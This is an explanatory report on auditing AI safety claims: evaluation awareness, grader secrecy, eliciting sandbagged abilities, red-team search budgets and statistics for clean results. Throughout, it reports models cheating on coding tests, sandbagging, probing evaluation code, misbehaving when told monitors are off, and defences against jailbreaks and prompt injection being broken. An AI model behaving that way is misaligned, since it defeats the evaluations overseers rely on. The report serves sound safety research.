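| Cheating on two EvilGenie coding tasks (Kimi) | 39% → 100% | 3% → 32% |
| Sandbagging (Kimi) | 43% → 96% | 0% → 0% |
| Honesty with a customer (reward-seeking GPT OSS) | 9% → 33% | under 1% → under 1% |

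The sandbagging test worked the other way round. Its cue was a note warning that the developers would remove some of the model's abilities if it scored high, and the invented documents made this threat credible.

Each ImpossibleBench task had one faulty test, so a program could pass all the tests only by cheating. Before the training, DeepSeek accepted that the monitor was off in 48% of its responses, and it cheated in a third of those. Afterwards, it accepted this in 84%. If it had still cheated in a third of those, it would have cheated in about 28% of all responses, but it did so in 58%. The training may have made cheating seem more attractive as well as safe, since the invented documents also stated that undetected cheating would earn credit.

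Haroen and colleagues checked whether their training had revealed an existing tendency or created a new one. For a test where Kimi could falsify data, they wrote two explanations for why monitoring was off and trained a separate copy of the model on documents giving each one. Bad behaviour rose by 24 and 45 percentage points when the cue in the test matched the documents. With the other copy's cue, the increases were small and not statistically significant, so the training had not made the models generally trusting or dishonest. Ordinary GPT OSS 120B, trained on the documents from the customer test, still misbehaved less than 1% of the time. The researchers concluded that at most a minority of the effect came from a change in the models' tendencies, but they could not rule out a change that appears only when the cue is present.

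The training also damaged the models' reasoning. On alignment tests, their written reasoning often shrank or disappeared, and they stopped reasoning about whether anyone was watching. Scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so a tester who looked only at those would have missed the damage. To counter this, the researchers sampled the model's answers to science questions after every second training step and adjusted the model towards the original wherever the two differed.

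The expected answers for one EvilGenie task contained hundreds of numbers. The instructions prohibited writing these numbers into the program but did not mention looking them up. After the training, Kimi looked them up even when it believed the monitor was on, which narrowed the gap. The researchers excluded this task after seeing the result, so the EvilGenie figures in the table are exploratory.

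If the gap does not widen, the auditor learns almost nothing. In the data test, Haroen and colleagues also placed the cue in a comment inside a script instead of in a banner displayed by the software. The gap hardly changed, even though they had instructed the model to misbehave when unobserved, because the model did not treat the comment as true. A null result can also mean that the scenario gave the model too little reason to misbehave. The method can provide evidence of a hidden tendency but cannot show that a model has none, and it does not make the model safer.

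### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Many safety arguments assume that the model lacks it or that it makes no difference. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases in a pre-release test by AISI. The same report describes tests in which OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

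A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. To look for an effect, Anthropic had a judge review readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and in 43% of audit transcripts awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

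It is not obvious whether a model that knew the protocol would do better or worse. In a November 2026 study for OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

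Results can also differ between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

A developer also cannot measure a model's awareness of being tested just by searching its reasoning for mentions of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to mark its answer whenever it recognized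 a test, and found that existing methods of reading its internal activity could not reliably predict the mark.

Some apparent awareness may be an effort to please researchers. Baek and colleagues suggest that models may misbehave in tests because they sense that researchers want an interesting result. Prompts in the style of AI researchers made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to judge that they were in a test, and training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to such cues. In one 20-billion-parameter model, the internal features that responded most to monitoring had more to do with ratings than with detection or self-protection. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Baek and colleagues say that current methods cannot separate a wish to please from scheming. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might sometimes misbehave in a test anyway.

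An auditor should therefore not assume that awareness always makes test results look too good. But a developer should not dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed an AISI test in which the model had attacked real people. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

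### What secrecy is worth

Kerckhoffs's principle does not require developers to publish everything. A private design can still hinder an attacker, who has to make exploratory attempts that take time and may be noticed. A company that had kept the TriShieldRAG specification to itself might have had the full protection until somebody guessed the trick. Some safeguards need a secret to work, such as the date of a surprise inspection. But outside reviewers cannot check a design they cannot see, and a developer may go on trusting a secret after it has leaked.

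How long a secret lasts depends partly on how much each attempt reveals. A pass-or-fail result gives a searcher at most one bit of information. If a grader could work in a million equally likely ways, 20 perfectly chosen attempts could identify the right one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Attempts during training are not nearly so well chosen, but there may be millions of them.

A safety argument may reasonably count on a secret if the developer can show that:

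- the secret is specific, and the developer knows which people and systems have access to it
- the developer can replace it quickly, and does so on a schedule as well as after a suspected leak
- the searcher gets too few attempts, or too little feedback, to work it out before the next replacement
- any harm between a leak and the replacement would be acceptable.

A secret design will usually fail the second condition. The developer should then show that the conclusion holds without the secret, or limit the claim to a period in which discovery is unlikely and any resulting damage would be tolerable.

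### Auditing T2

T2 is the premise that the agent does not know how the grader works. For the task of calculating tax on an invoice, T2 covers at least four facts.

| Fact | How the agent could learn it | Key or design? | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader runs tests, and nobody reads the code | Published accounts of similar training | Design | Look for any program that passes, correct or not |
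| The tests use ordinary invoices | Published test suites, or a pattern in what has passed | Design | Ignore invoices with two tax rates |
| The 20 exact invoices and their answers | The test files, if T3 fails, or the grader's replies | Key, if the company replaces them | Store the 20 answers |
| Which tasks are training and which come from customers | Tidy instructions or missing business records | Design | Behave differently with customers |

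The company has treated all four as secrets, but it can replace only the invoices and their answers. It also cannot assume that the agent won't try to find out the rest. When AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, all five cheated, and Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) lists probing the evaluation software among their methods. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that OpenAI found similar behaviour during a training run, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code. The agent can also learn to exploit the grader without being able to describe it, because training reinforces any shortcut that passes.

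To see how much the argument depends on T2, the company can give a copy of the agent an accurate description of the grader and count how often it uses special-casing. A prompt is a sensible place to start, because the description is true. If the count doesn't change, that is weak evidence, since the agent may suspect a test and hold back.

Suppose instead that special-casing rises from one attempt in 200 to one in 20. With the pass rates used in the audit of T1, it would make up half of all attempts after about five rounds rather than nine, so keeping the grader secret would have delayed the problem by about four rounds.

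The company should therefore narrow T2 to the premise that the agent does not know the invoices and answers currently in the tests, and say how often it replaces them. The rest of the argument must then hold even if the agent knows the other three facts. At present it doesn't, because a program that ignores invoices with two tax rates would still pass the tests.

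## Repeating the search with stronger methods

Premises such as "the red team found no way past the filter" and "the model is not able to do this" rest on a search that somebody decided to stop. An auditor can test such a premise by resuming the search with better methods and a larger budget. If the stronger search succeeds, the premise was false. If it also fails, the premise has more support, but how much more depends on what the search could have found.

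When the premise is about a model's abilities, researchers call this work elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training to draw out the most a model can do.

### From better prompts to further training

The methods in this table run roughly from the cheapest to the most powerful.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Abilities that poor instructions left unused | Abilities the model hides however the tester words the request |
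| Many samples | Successes that happen only now and then | Anything the model never tries |
| More computing power per attempt | Long tasks, and recovery from early mistakes | Solutions that need a different approach from the one the model began with |
| Tools | Abilities that depend on running code or checking results | Abilities that need a tool the tester didn't supply |
| Human experts | Unusual ideas, fitted to the design of the safeguard | Exploits that take millions of tries |
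| Fine-tuning (further training on correct examples) | Abilities the model hides | Tasks for which nobody can write a correct example |
| Reinforcement learning | Abilities the tester can score but not demonstrate | Abilities the model avoids using during training |

Repeated sampling is the simplest method to reason about. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts will usually fail a single test, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

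A tester should not skip the simple methods, because one that takes more compute doesn't always find everything they do. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods on two models that other researchers had trained to hide their capabilities. Full fine-tuning brought their accuracy to only 28% and 18%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt brought it to 58% and 51%.

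### How much more a larger budget finds

Models read and write text in short fragments called tokens. Testers usually limit how many a model can use on each attempt, so an attempt may fail only because the model ran out of tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how results change as this limit rises. It gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five public benchmarks, and added AISI's results from two hacking evaluations with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

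The effect depended heavily on the task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. In AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit.

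Successes that come only with a larger token budget matter most when the claim is that a model can't do something. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The longer runs cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

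Newer models also make better use of a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for its successor.

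If results stop improving, the model may have reached its limit, but the test may also be limiting its performance. HealthBench scores barely changed with more tokens, but when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best, the share of answers above their passing mark rose by 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points if it was not. A tester who forbids second attempts, or gives no feedback, may underestimate an attacker who has both.

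A model can also get stuck on its first idea. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with training other AI models. On harder problems, the agents used extra tokens to refine their first strategy and rarely found a better one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving. At the largest budgets, however, a fresh attempt was a better use of tokens than a longer run. Before concluding that a model has reached its limit, a tester should restart it several times and push it towards different approaches.

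Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the task, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for measuring typical performance. But an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay more per success, so a safety argument may need tests with a larger budget.

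### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers often test their defences against a list of known attacks. This shows how well they work against attackers who don't know the defences exist.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against attacks adapted to each defence. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

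The defences worked in four ways. Some added warnings or reminders to the prompt, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some used a separate filter, and some relied on keeping a secret from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence's design. Their automated attacks all repeated the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, and using the best to propose more. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

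Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that worked by changing the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but the adapted search got past both more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

One defence that relied on a secret ran the model a second time with a different, hidden instruction and compared its actions in the two runs. The automated search beat this defence 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design, and 76% of the time even without being told how it worked.

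On a selected set of scenarios, one automated search succeeded in 69%, while hundreds of human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Because the contestants' results are pooled, they don't show that a typical person would beat the search. But the gap does show that many exploits can remain when an automated attack finds none.

These results show that well-equipped attackers can break the defences, but they are weaker evidence of how many real attackers would. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large amount of computing power and deliberately did not measure how little would have been enough. When they attacked the filters, their search could also use each filter's confidence score, which an outsider may not be able to see. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. If a developer claims only that, an audit should test the claim with an unsophisticated attacker.

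The researchers also checked their successful attacks by hand. An automated attack is an optimizer, so it can learn to exploit flaws in the program that checks whether an attack has worked. An auditor who runs a large search should expect some of the apparent successes to come from such flaws.

### Planting something for the search to find

A search that finds no problems is more convincing if the searchers have shown they can find problems that exist. An auditor can test this by planting a known problem without telling the searchers where it is.

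To test elicitation methods, researchers train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, then check whether a method can bring it out without the password.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a contest. A red team gave testers five models, two of which were sandbaggers. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The remaining three were not sandbagging, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to make them look suspicious.

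The testers first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one model in five correctly. They gave each of the three ordinary models more than a 90% chance of being a sandbagger, and said they were confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment. The rules may have encouraged exaggeration, because a team needed to put at least 90% on a sandbagger to win, but the testers had still suspected the wrong models.

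The testers' prompts had misled them, because many helped ordinary models as much as the sandbaggers, or more. Some prompts were deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, and the testers had expected only a sandbagger to improve in response. They suspected one ordinary model because it did worse than they expected for its apparent size. It was a copy of a small model they already trusted, padded with extra layers that did nothing.

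The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution to a task, and measured how much each model improved. Cedar's scores jumped, and they caught it. They also cleared one of the ordinary models but became less suspicious of Oak, so they finished with two right out of five. Training Oak on other tasks had not uncovered its hacking ability, and the testers ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

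#### When training raises everyone's score

Fine-tuning on the right task exposed both sandbaggers, but it also improved models that weren't sandbagging. One ordinary model gained 10 points on science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Even Oak's gain is partly ambiguous. Its password restored only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the password lock.

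Whether a model was hiding an ability or learned it during training matters for some premises but not others. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out an attack, and after a little training it can. If the people the developer is worried about could train the model the same way, the claim is false for practical purposes either way. If the developer claims instead that the model does not sandbag, the same improvement is only weak evidence against that, because the training may have taught the model the ability. A tester then needs to give identical training to a comparable model known to be honest, and even this comparison misled the contest's testers when they tried it with prompts.

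Taylor and colleagues recommend using training to remove any sandbagging, because removing it proved easier than detecting it. Their evidence comes from one team of testers, and both sandbaggers in the main contest were built from the same original model. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might also resist training better than one with a lock.

Researchers can study different questions by planting other problems. Haroen and colleagues changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They could show that the model was willing to sandbag in general, but not that it was sandbagging on a particular test.

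#### Models that avoid the rewarded behaviour

For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct example for fine-tuning. If testers can at least score the results, they can use reinforcement learning instead. But this training can't reinforce the right behaviour if the model never tries it. When a model deliberately limits what it tries in order to influence its own training, researchers call this exploration hacking.

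Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task mentioned a software library that safety testers use. The model passed about 65% of tests without that cue and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored the hidden ability in a weakly locked version but not in a strongly locked one. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model unlocked even the strongly locked version in about 100 training steps.

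The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on how the model hid its knowledge. On multiple-choice biology questions, accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% for a model that tried to pick any wrong answer, but did not improve for one that always tried to pick the shortest answer.

A tester who didn't know about the planted lock might have concluded from the flat results that the model had no further ability. Jang and colleagues could rule this out because they had measured what the model could do without the cue, and because similar training improved an unlocked model. Their locks were fairly crude, though, and monitoring programs detected them easily.

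Testers may do better by combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that the combination reliably restored hidden abilities even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, adds in a summary that reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the grader. The combination also depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. If it could, it might perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

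#### Changing the model's internal activity

Planted locks can also show that a promising method does not work. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) found that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's internal settings could considerably improve its performance. Taylor and colleagues later got only small and inconsistent improvements, and noise often improved ordinary models too. In eleven other locked models, noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden ability. A tester who relied on noise and saw no improvement would have learned very little about those models.

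That last test comes from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, who proposed a more precise method. At each layer of a model, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compare the average activity when the model answers honestly with the average when it sandbags. The difference gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. They then replace the activity with

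h − (h · v)v + t v

where h · v is how far the activity currently lies along that direction, and t is how far it lies when the model is honest. Everything else about the activity stays the same. Earlier methods pushed the activity by a fixed amount, which often failed because the lock worked like a switch. The model's score stayed low until the activity crossed a threshold, and then jumped.

Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores in all eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did. It needed only two to five pairs of examples. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology, so a tester may not need dangerous examples. However, a direction from a model told to sandbag did not work on one trained to do so.

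The method also failed on models with an additional defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Grafting left these models scoring slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The models performed almost normally with the password, so they still had the ability that both methods had failed to recover. In another model of this type, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only its choice of answer, but most of its text was incoherent, and the figure for coherent answers was 35%.

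Niyigaba and colleagues found a different pattern. Fine-tuning recovered little from their two password-locked models, but it brought one of their circuit-broken models to 58% accuracy. The studies used different models and training settings, so a developer cannot cite either as proof that fine-tuning would have found a hidden ability. The developer should lock an ability in a copy of its own model and test whether fine-tuning recovers it.

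Grafting also requires at least a few cases in which the model behaves honestly, and a model that never shows an ability provides none. Planted locks cannot remove this limit. Le and colleagues had not tested the method on sandbagging that arose naturally.

### Crediting a safeguard with refusals it did not cause

A stronger search can show that a safeguard is weaker than its developer thought. Testers can also mistakenly credit a safeguard with stopping attacks that failed for some other reason.

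Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a model, sends it 100 harmful requests, and gets 100 refusals. The filter may have blocked all of them, or it may have blocked none and the model may have refused them all. In the second case, the company will lose its protection if it later puts the filter in front of a more compliant model.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted a filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. They could tell the two apart because the filter sends a fixed message when it blocks a request, and the model never answers. They calculated the filter's share of all refusals in three situations, using the same filter and the same two models.

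| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter, per 100 requests | Refused by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the harmful request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last situation cannot occur in real use, because an attacker would not supply the undisguised request. It arises when testers, often by following existing test software, give the filter that request, which only they have. A developer who reported the result would be describing a filter that had been given the request without its disguise.

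In another comparison, the model's own refusals made a filter that could not read images look effective against harmful requests sent as images. The system with that filter refused 91 of 100 requests, but the filter blocked none of them. The system with a filter that could read images refused all 100, and the filter blocked 99. With a model that usually answered such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, about as often with either of two text-only filters, and 2% of the time with the filter that read images.

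The filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much protection it adds. If a filter blocks 30 requests, all 30 refusals are attributed to it, even if the model would have refused them all anyway. To find out what the filter adds, the tester has to run the same attacks with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did. A red team should likewise record why its attempts failed, because an attempt that ended when a tool crashed or the tokens ran out is not evidence that any safeguard works.

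### When to stop

An auditor could always ask for one more search. A developer needs to know in advance what would be enough, and four conditions seem reasonable:

- The search has at least the budget of the opponent that the argument is about.
- The searchers know the design of the system and have adapted their methods to it.
- They find most of the exploits that somebody has planted, including kinds they were not told to expect.
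- Further searching, by more than one method, has stopped producing anything new.

The search budget should match the resources of the particular opponent in the safety claim. A claim about casual attackers needs a smaller search than a claim about a government or a long training run. A developer that can't match the opponent's resources can give the searchers advantages to compensate, such as the source code or a score after each attempt, but it should use planted exploits to check that these advantages are large enough.

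Deciding whether a search has stopped producing anything new takes some care, because a small gain from a small increase in budget is easy to dismiss. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and convert it into a rate per tenfold increase. If y(B) is the score in percent at budget B, the rate is

(y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They treat a rate below 1 point as nearly flat. A score that goes from 40.0% to 40.2% has a rate of about 0.7, which is nearly flat, while one that goes from 40% to 41% has a rate of 3.3 and is still rising.

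On TerminalBench, for example, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, raising the budget by 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, added an average of 1.3 points. At the same pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. All six models were still above the threshold. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls a minimum informative budget, by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve get harder as its budget grows.

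When one method stops finding new exploits, there may still be others that it cannot find, so the search should include at least two methods that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as human experts and an automated attack.

### Auditing T4

T4 is the report that a red team made 2,000 attempts and found no way to pass the hidden tests without doing the task. The agent will have 10 million training episodes, 5,000 times as many tries. If an exploit turned up once in 100,000 tries, the red team would have had a 2% chance of seeing it, while the agent would find it about 100 times during training and be rewarded each time.

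A thoughtful engineer's attempt is probably worth more than one of the agent's, since an engineer can plan an exploit that the agent would have to find by chance. But for the budgets to be equal, each attempt would have to be worth 5,000 episodes, and the company has no evidence for a figure like that. The auditor should also ask how the 2,000 attempts ended. If 600 of them failed because the grader timed out, the red team made only 1,400 real attempts.

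T4 does no better on the other conditions. The engineers who wrote the tests also briefed the red team, so the team knew only the parts of the design that those engineers thought worth mentioning. Nobody planted an exploit to see if the team would notice it. The team found nothing from start to finish, so there is no record of finds slowing down, and no way to tell whether the search was about to succeed or was hopeless from the beginning.

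The company can fix the planting problem with little effort. Someone who did not write the tests could prepare ten altered versions of the test set, each with a different gap. One might contain no invoices with discounts, so that a program that ignores discounts would pass. The red team would get these mixed in with unaltered sets. If it found only two of the ten gaps, its clean report on the real tests would be weak evidence, with a strength of about 0.11 on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. If it found eight, the strength would be about 0.67, and the report would be reasonable evidence against exploits of a similar kind. Both figures assume that real gaps are as easy to find as the planted ones.

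A stronger search would use the same kind of optimizer as the training run. The company could isolate a copy of the agent from any real work, tell it everything about the grader except the stored answers, and reward it for code that passes the hidden tests but fails a second, more thorough set. The copy would probably need far fewer than 10 million episodes to find an exploit, because it would be trained to find one. People outside the original team should write the second set, or it may omit the same invoices. They should also read the programs that score best, since the copy could earn its reward with correct code that a faulty test in the second set rejects.

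If the second set included invoices with two tax rates, this search would almost certainly find the program that ignores them. T4 would still accurately describe what the red team did, but the company would have to give up the unstated premise that made the report reassuring, which was that the red team would have found any exploit that training could find.

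## Turning "nothing was found" into a number

When a red team finds no exploits, statistics can help estimate how often further attempts might find one. A clean result limits how common exploits could be among attempts like the ones the red team made. A record of rare finds or near misses can support a rougher estimate of what the team missed.

### The rule of three

As with guesses at the medicine cabinet's lock, n independent attempts that each have a chance p of revealing an exploit all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result becomes more surprising as p rises, and statisticians usually set the limit at the value of p that makes the chance of a clean result 5%:

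(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the true rate were above 3/n, a search of n attempts would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The chance that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible high rates were beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

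*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates these limits for published safety tests. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harm rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%, or one in 701.

The rule requires the attempts to resemble the use that the claim is about, and the testers to notice every failure. It also requires independence, which red teams rarely achieve because they try many variations on a few ideas. Let m be the number of attempts per idea, and ρ the correlation between the results of attempts that share an idea. A common correction divides n by

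1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a team makes 25 attempts at each idea and ρ is 0.1, it has to divide its total number of attempts by 3.4, so 2,000 attempts count as about 590 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, and that developers seldom publish the figures needed to make it. For its Claude 2 report, for instance, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. It counted four problem prompts but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

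Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if each prompt is based on the reply to the last. Under this rule, one trial that finds no exploit tells us little, since the next could still have a 95% chance of success. It can still be good evidence if the expert has a known record. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable fall by a factor of nine.

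The rule fails more thoroughly against an opponent who searches for exploits, because p depends on how the attempts are made as well as on the system. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, and no number of further attempts from that set would have revealed their weakness.

### What T4 allows

None of the 2,000 attempts reported in T4 found an exploit. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an agent whose attempts were like the red team's would find an exploit 15,000 times in 10 million training episodes.

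The company might reply that the true rate is surely far lower. The table shows how low it would have to be.

| Rate per attempt | Expected finds in 10 million episodes | Chance of at least one | Clean attempts needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 15,000 | Practically certain | 2,000 |
| One in a million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
| One in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300 million |
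| One in a billion | 0.01 | Just under 1% | 3 billion |

To keep the chance that the agent finds an exploit below 1%, the company needs a rate of about one exploit per billion episodes. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion clean attempts, 300 times as many as the episodes in the training run. For the red team's 2,000 attempts to be enough, each would have to count for as much as 1.5 million of the agent's episodes.

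The expected finds in the table are also too low if training rewards the exploit, because rewarded behavior becomes more common. In the calculation used to audit T1, special-casing became 1.8 times as common each round, relative to honest work. At that rate, an exploit that began at one attempt in a million would make up half of all attempts after about 24 rounds. Even the first find therefore matters, and the company cannot treat ten finds in 10 million as a tolerable error rate.

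### Counting what turned up only once

The rule of three uses only the fact that a search found nothing. If the searchers found some problems, the pattern of those discoveries is also informative.

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts, sort the failures into types, and find that eight types appear exactly once. If they pick one of the attempts at random, there is an 8 in 10,000 chance that it is the only example of its type, and so would be new to someone who had seen all the others. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new type should therefore be about the same, 0.08%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, the number of types seen once divided by the number of attempts. Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

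Marcel Böhme brought the method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each kind of program behaviour as a species. The method doesn't assume anything about how common each species is, and in practice it performs close to the best possible estimator. Its general guarantee is looser, with a mean squared error below 1/n for n attempts. For 10,000 attempts, that allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, about 12 times the estimate in this example.

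The method fails for a clean search if it counts only exploits, because no exploit appeared exactly once and the estimate is therefore zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to avoid this by counting harmless behaviours as well. The first exploit would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an exploit. If the red team behind T4 looked back over its 2,000 attempts and found 40 kinds of behaviour that had occurred only once, the limit would be about 2%. That is weaker than the 0.15% from the rule of three, but the company would also learn that the team was still regularly finding new behaviour when it stopped.

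The basic estimate assumes that the search does not change as it goes on. Many automated software-testing programs do change their search, because they keep inputs that produced something new and build on them. This raises the chance of hitting a particular flaw during the search, so an estimate based on the whole record can be too low for the next attempt. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this error adaptive bias and develops estimators that correct for it in that setting. A training run also adapts, but by a different mechanism, so a company would have to show that such a correction works for training.

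### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors can do the same with two red teams that work separately. Say the first team finds 12 exploits and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the exploits, there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. In general, with n₁ and n₂ finds and m in common, the estimate is

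N = n₁n₂/m

The teams found 16 different exploits between them, so about four remain.

This capture-recapture estimate assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 exploits, and six are so obvious that both teams are sure to find them. One team also finds six of the 34 difficult ones and the other finds four, probably with at most one in common. The formula then gives a total of 17 to 20, so the company believes that only a few exploits remain undiscovered when more than 20 do.

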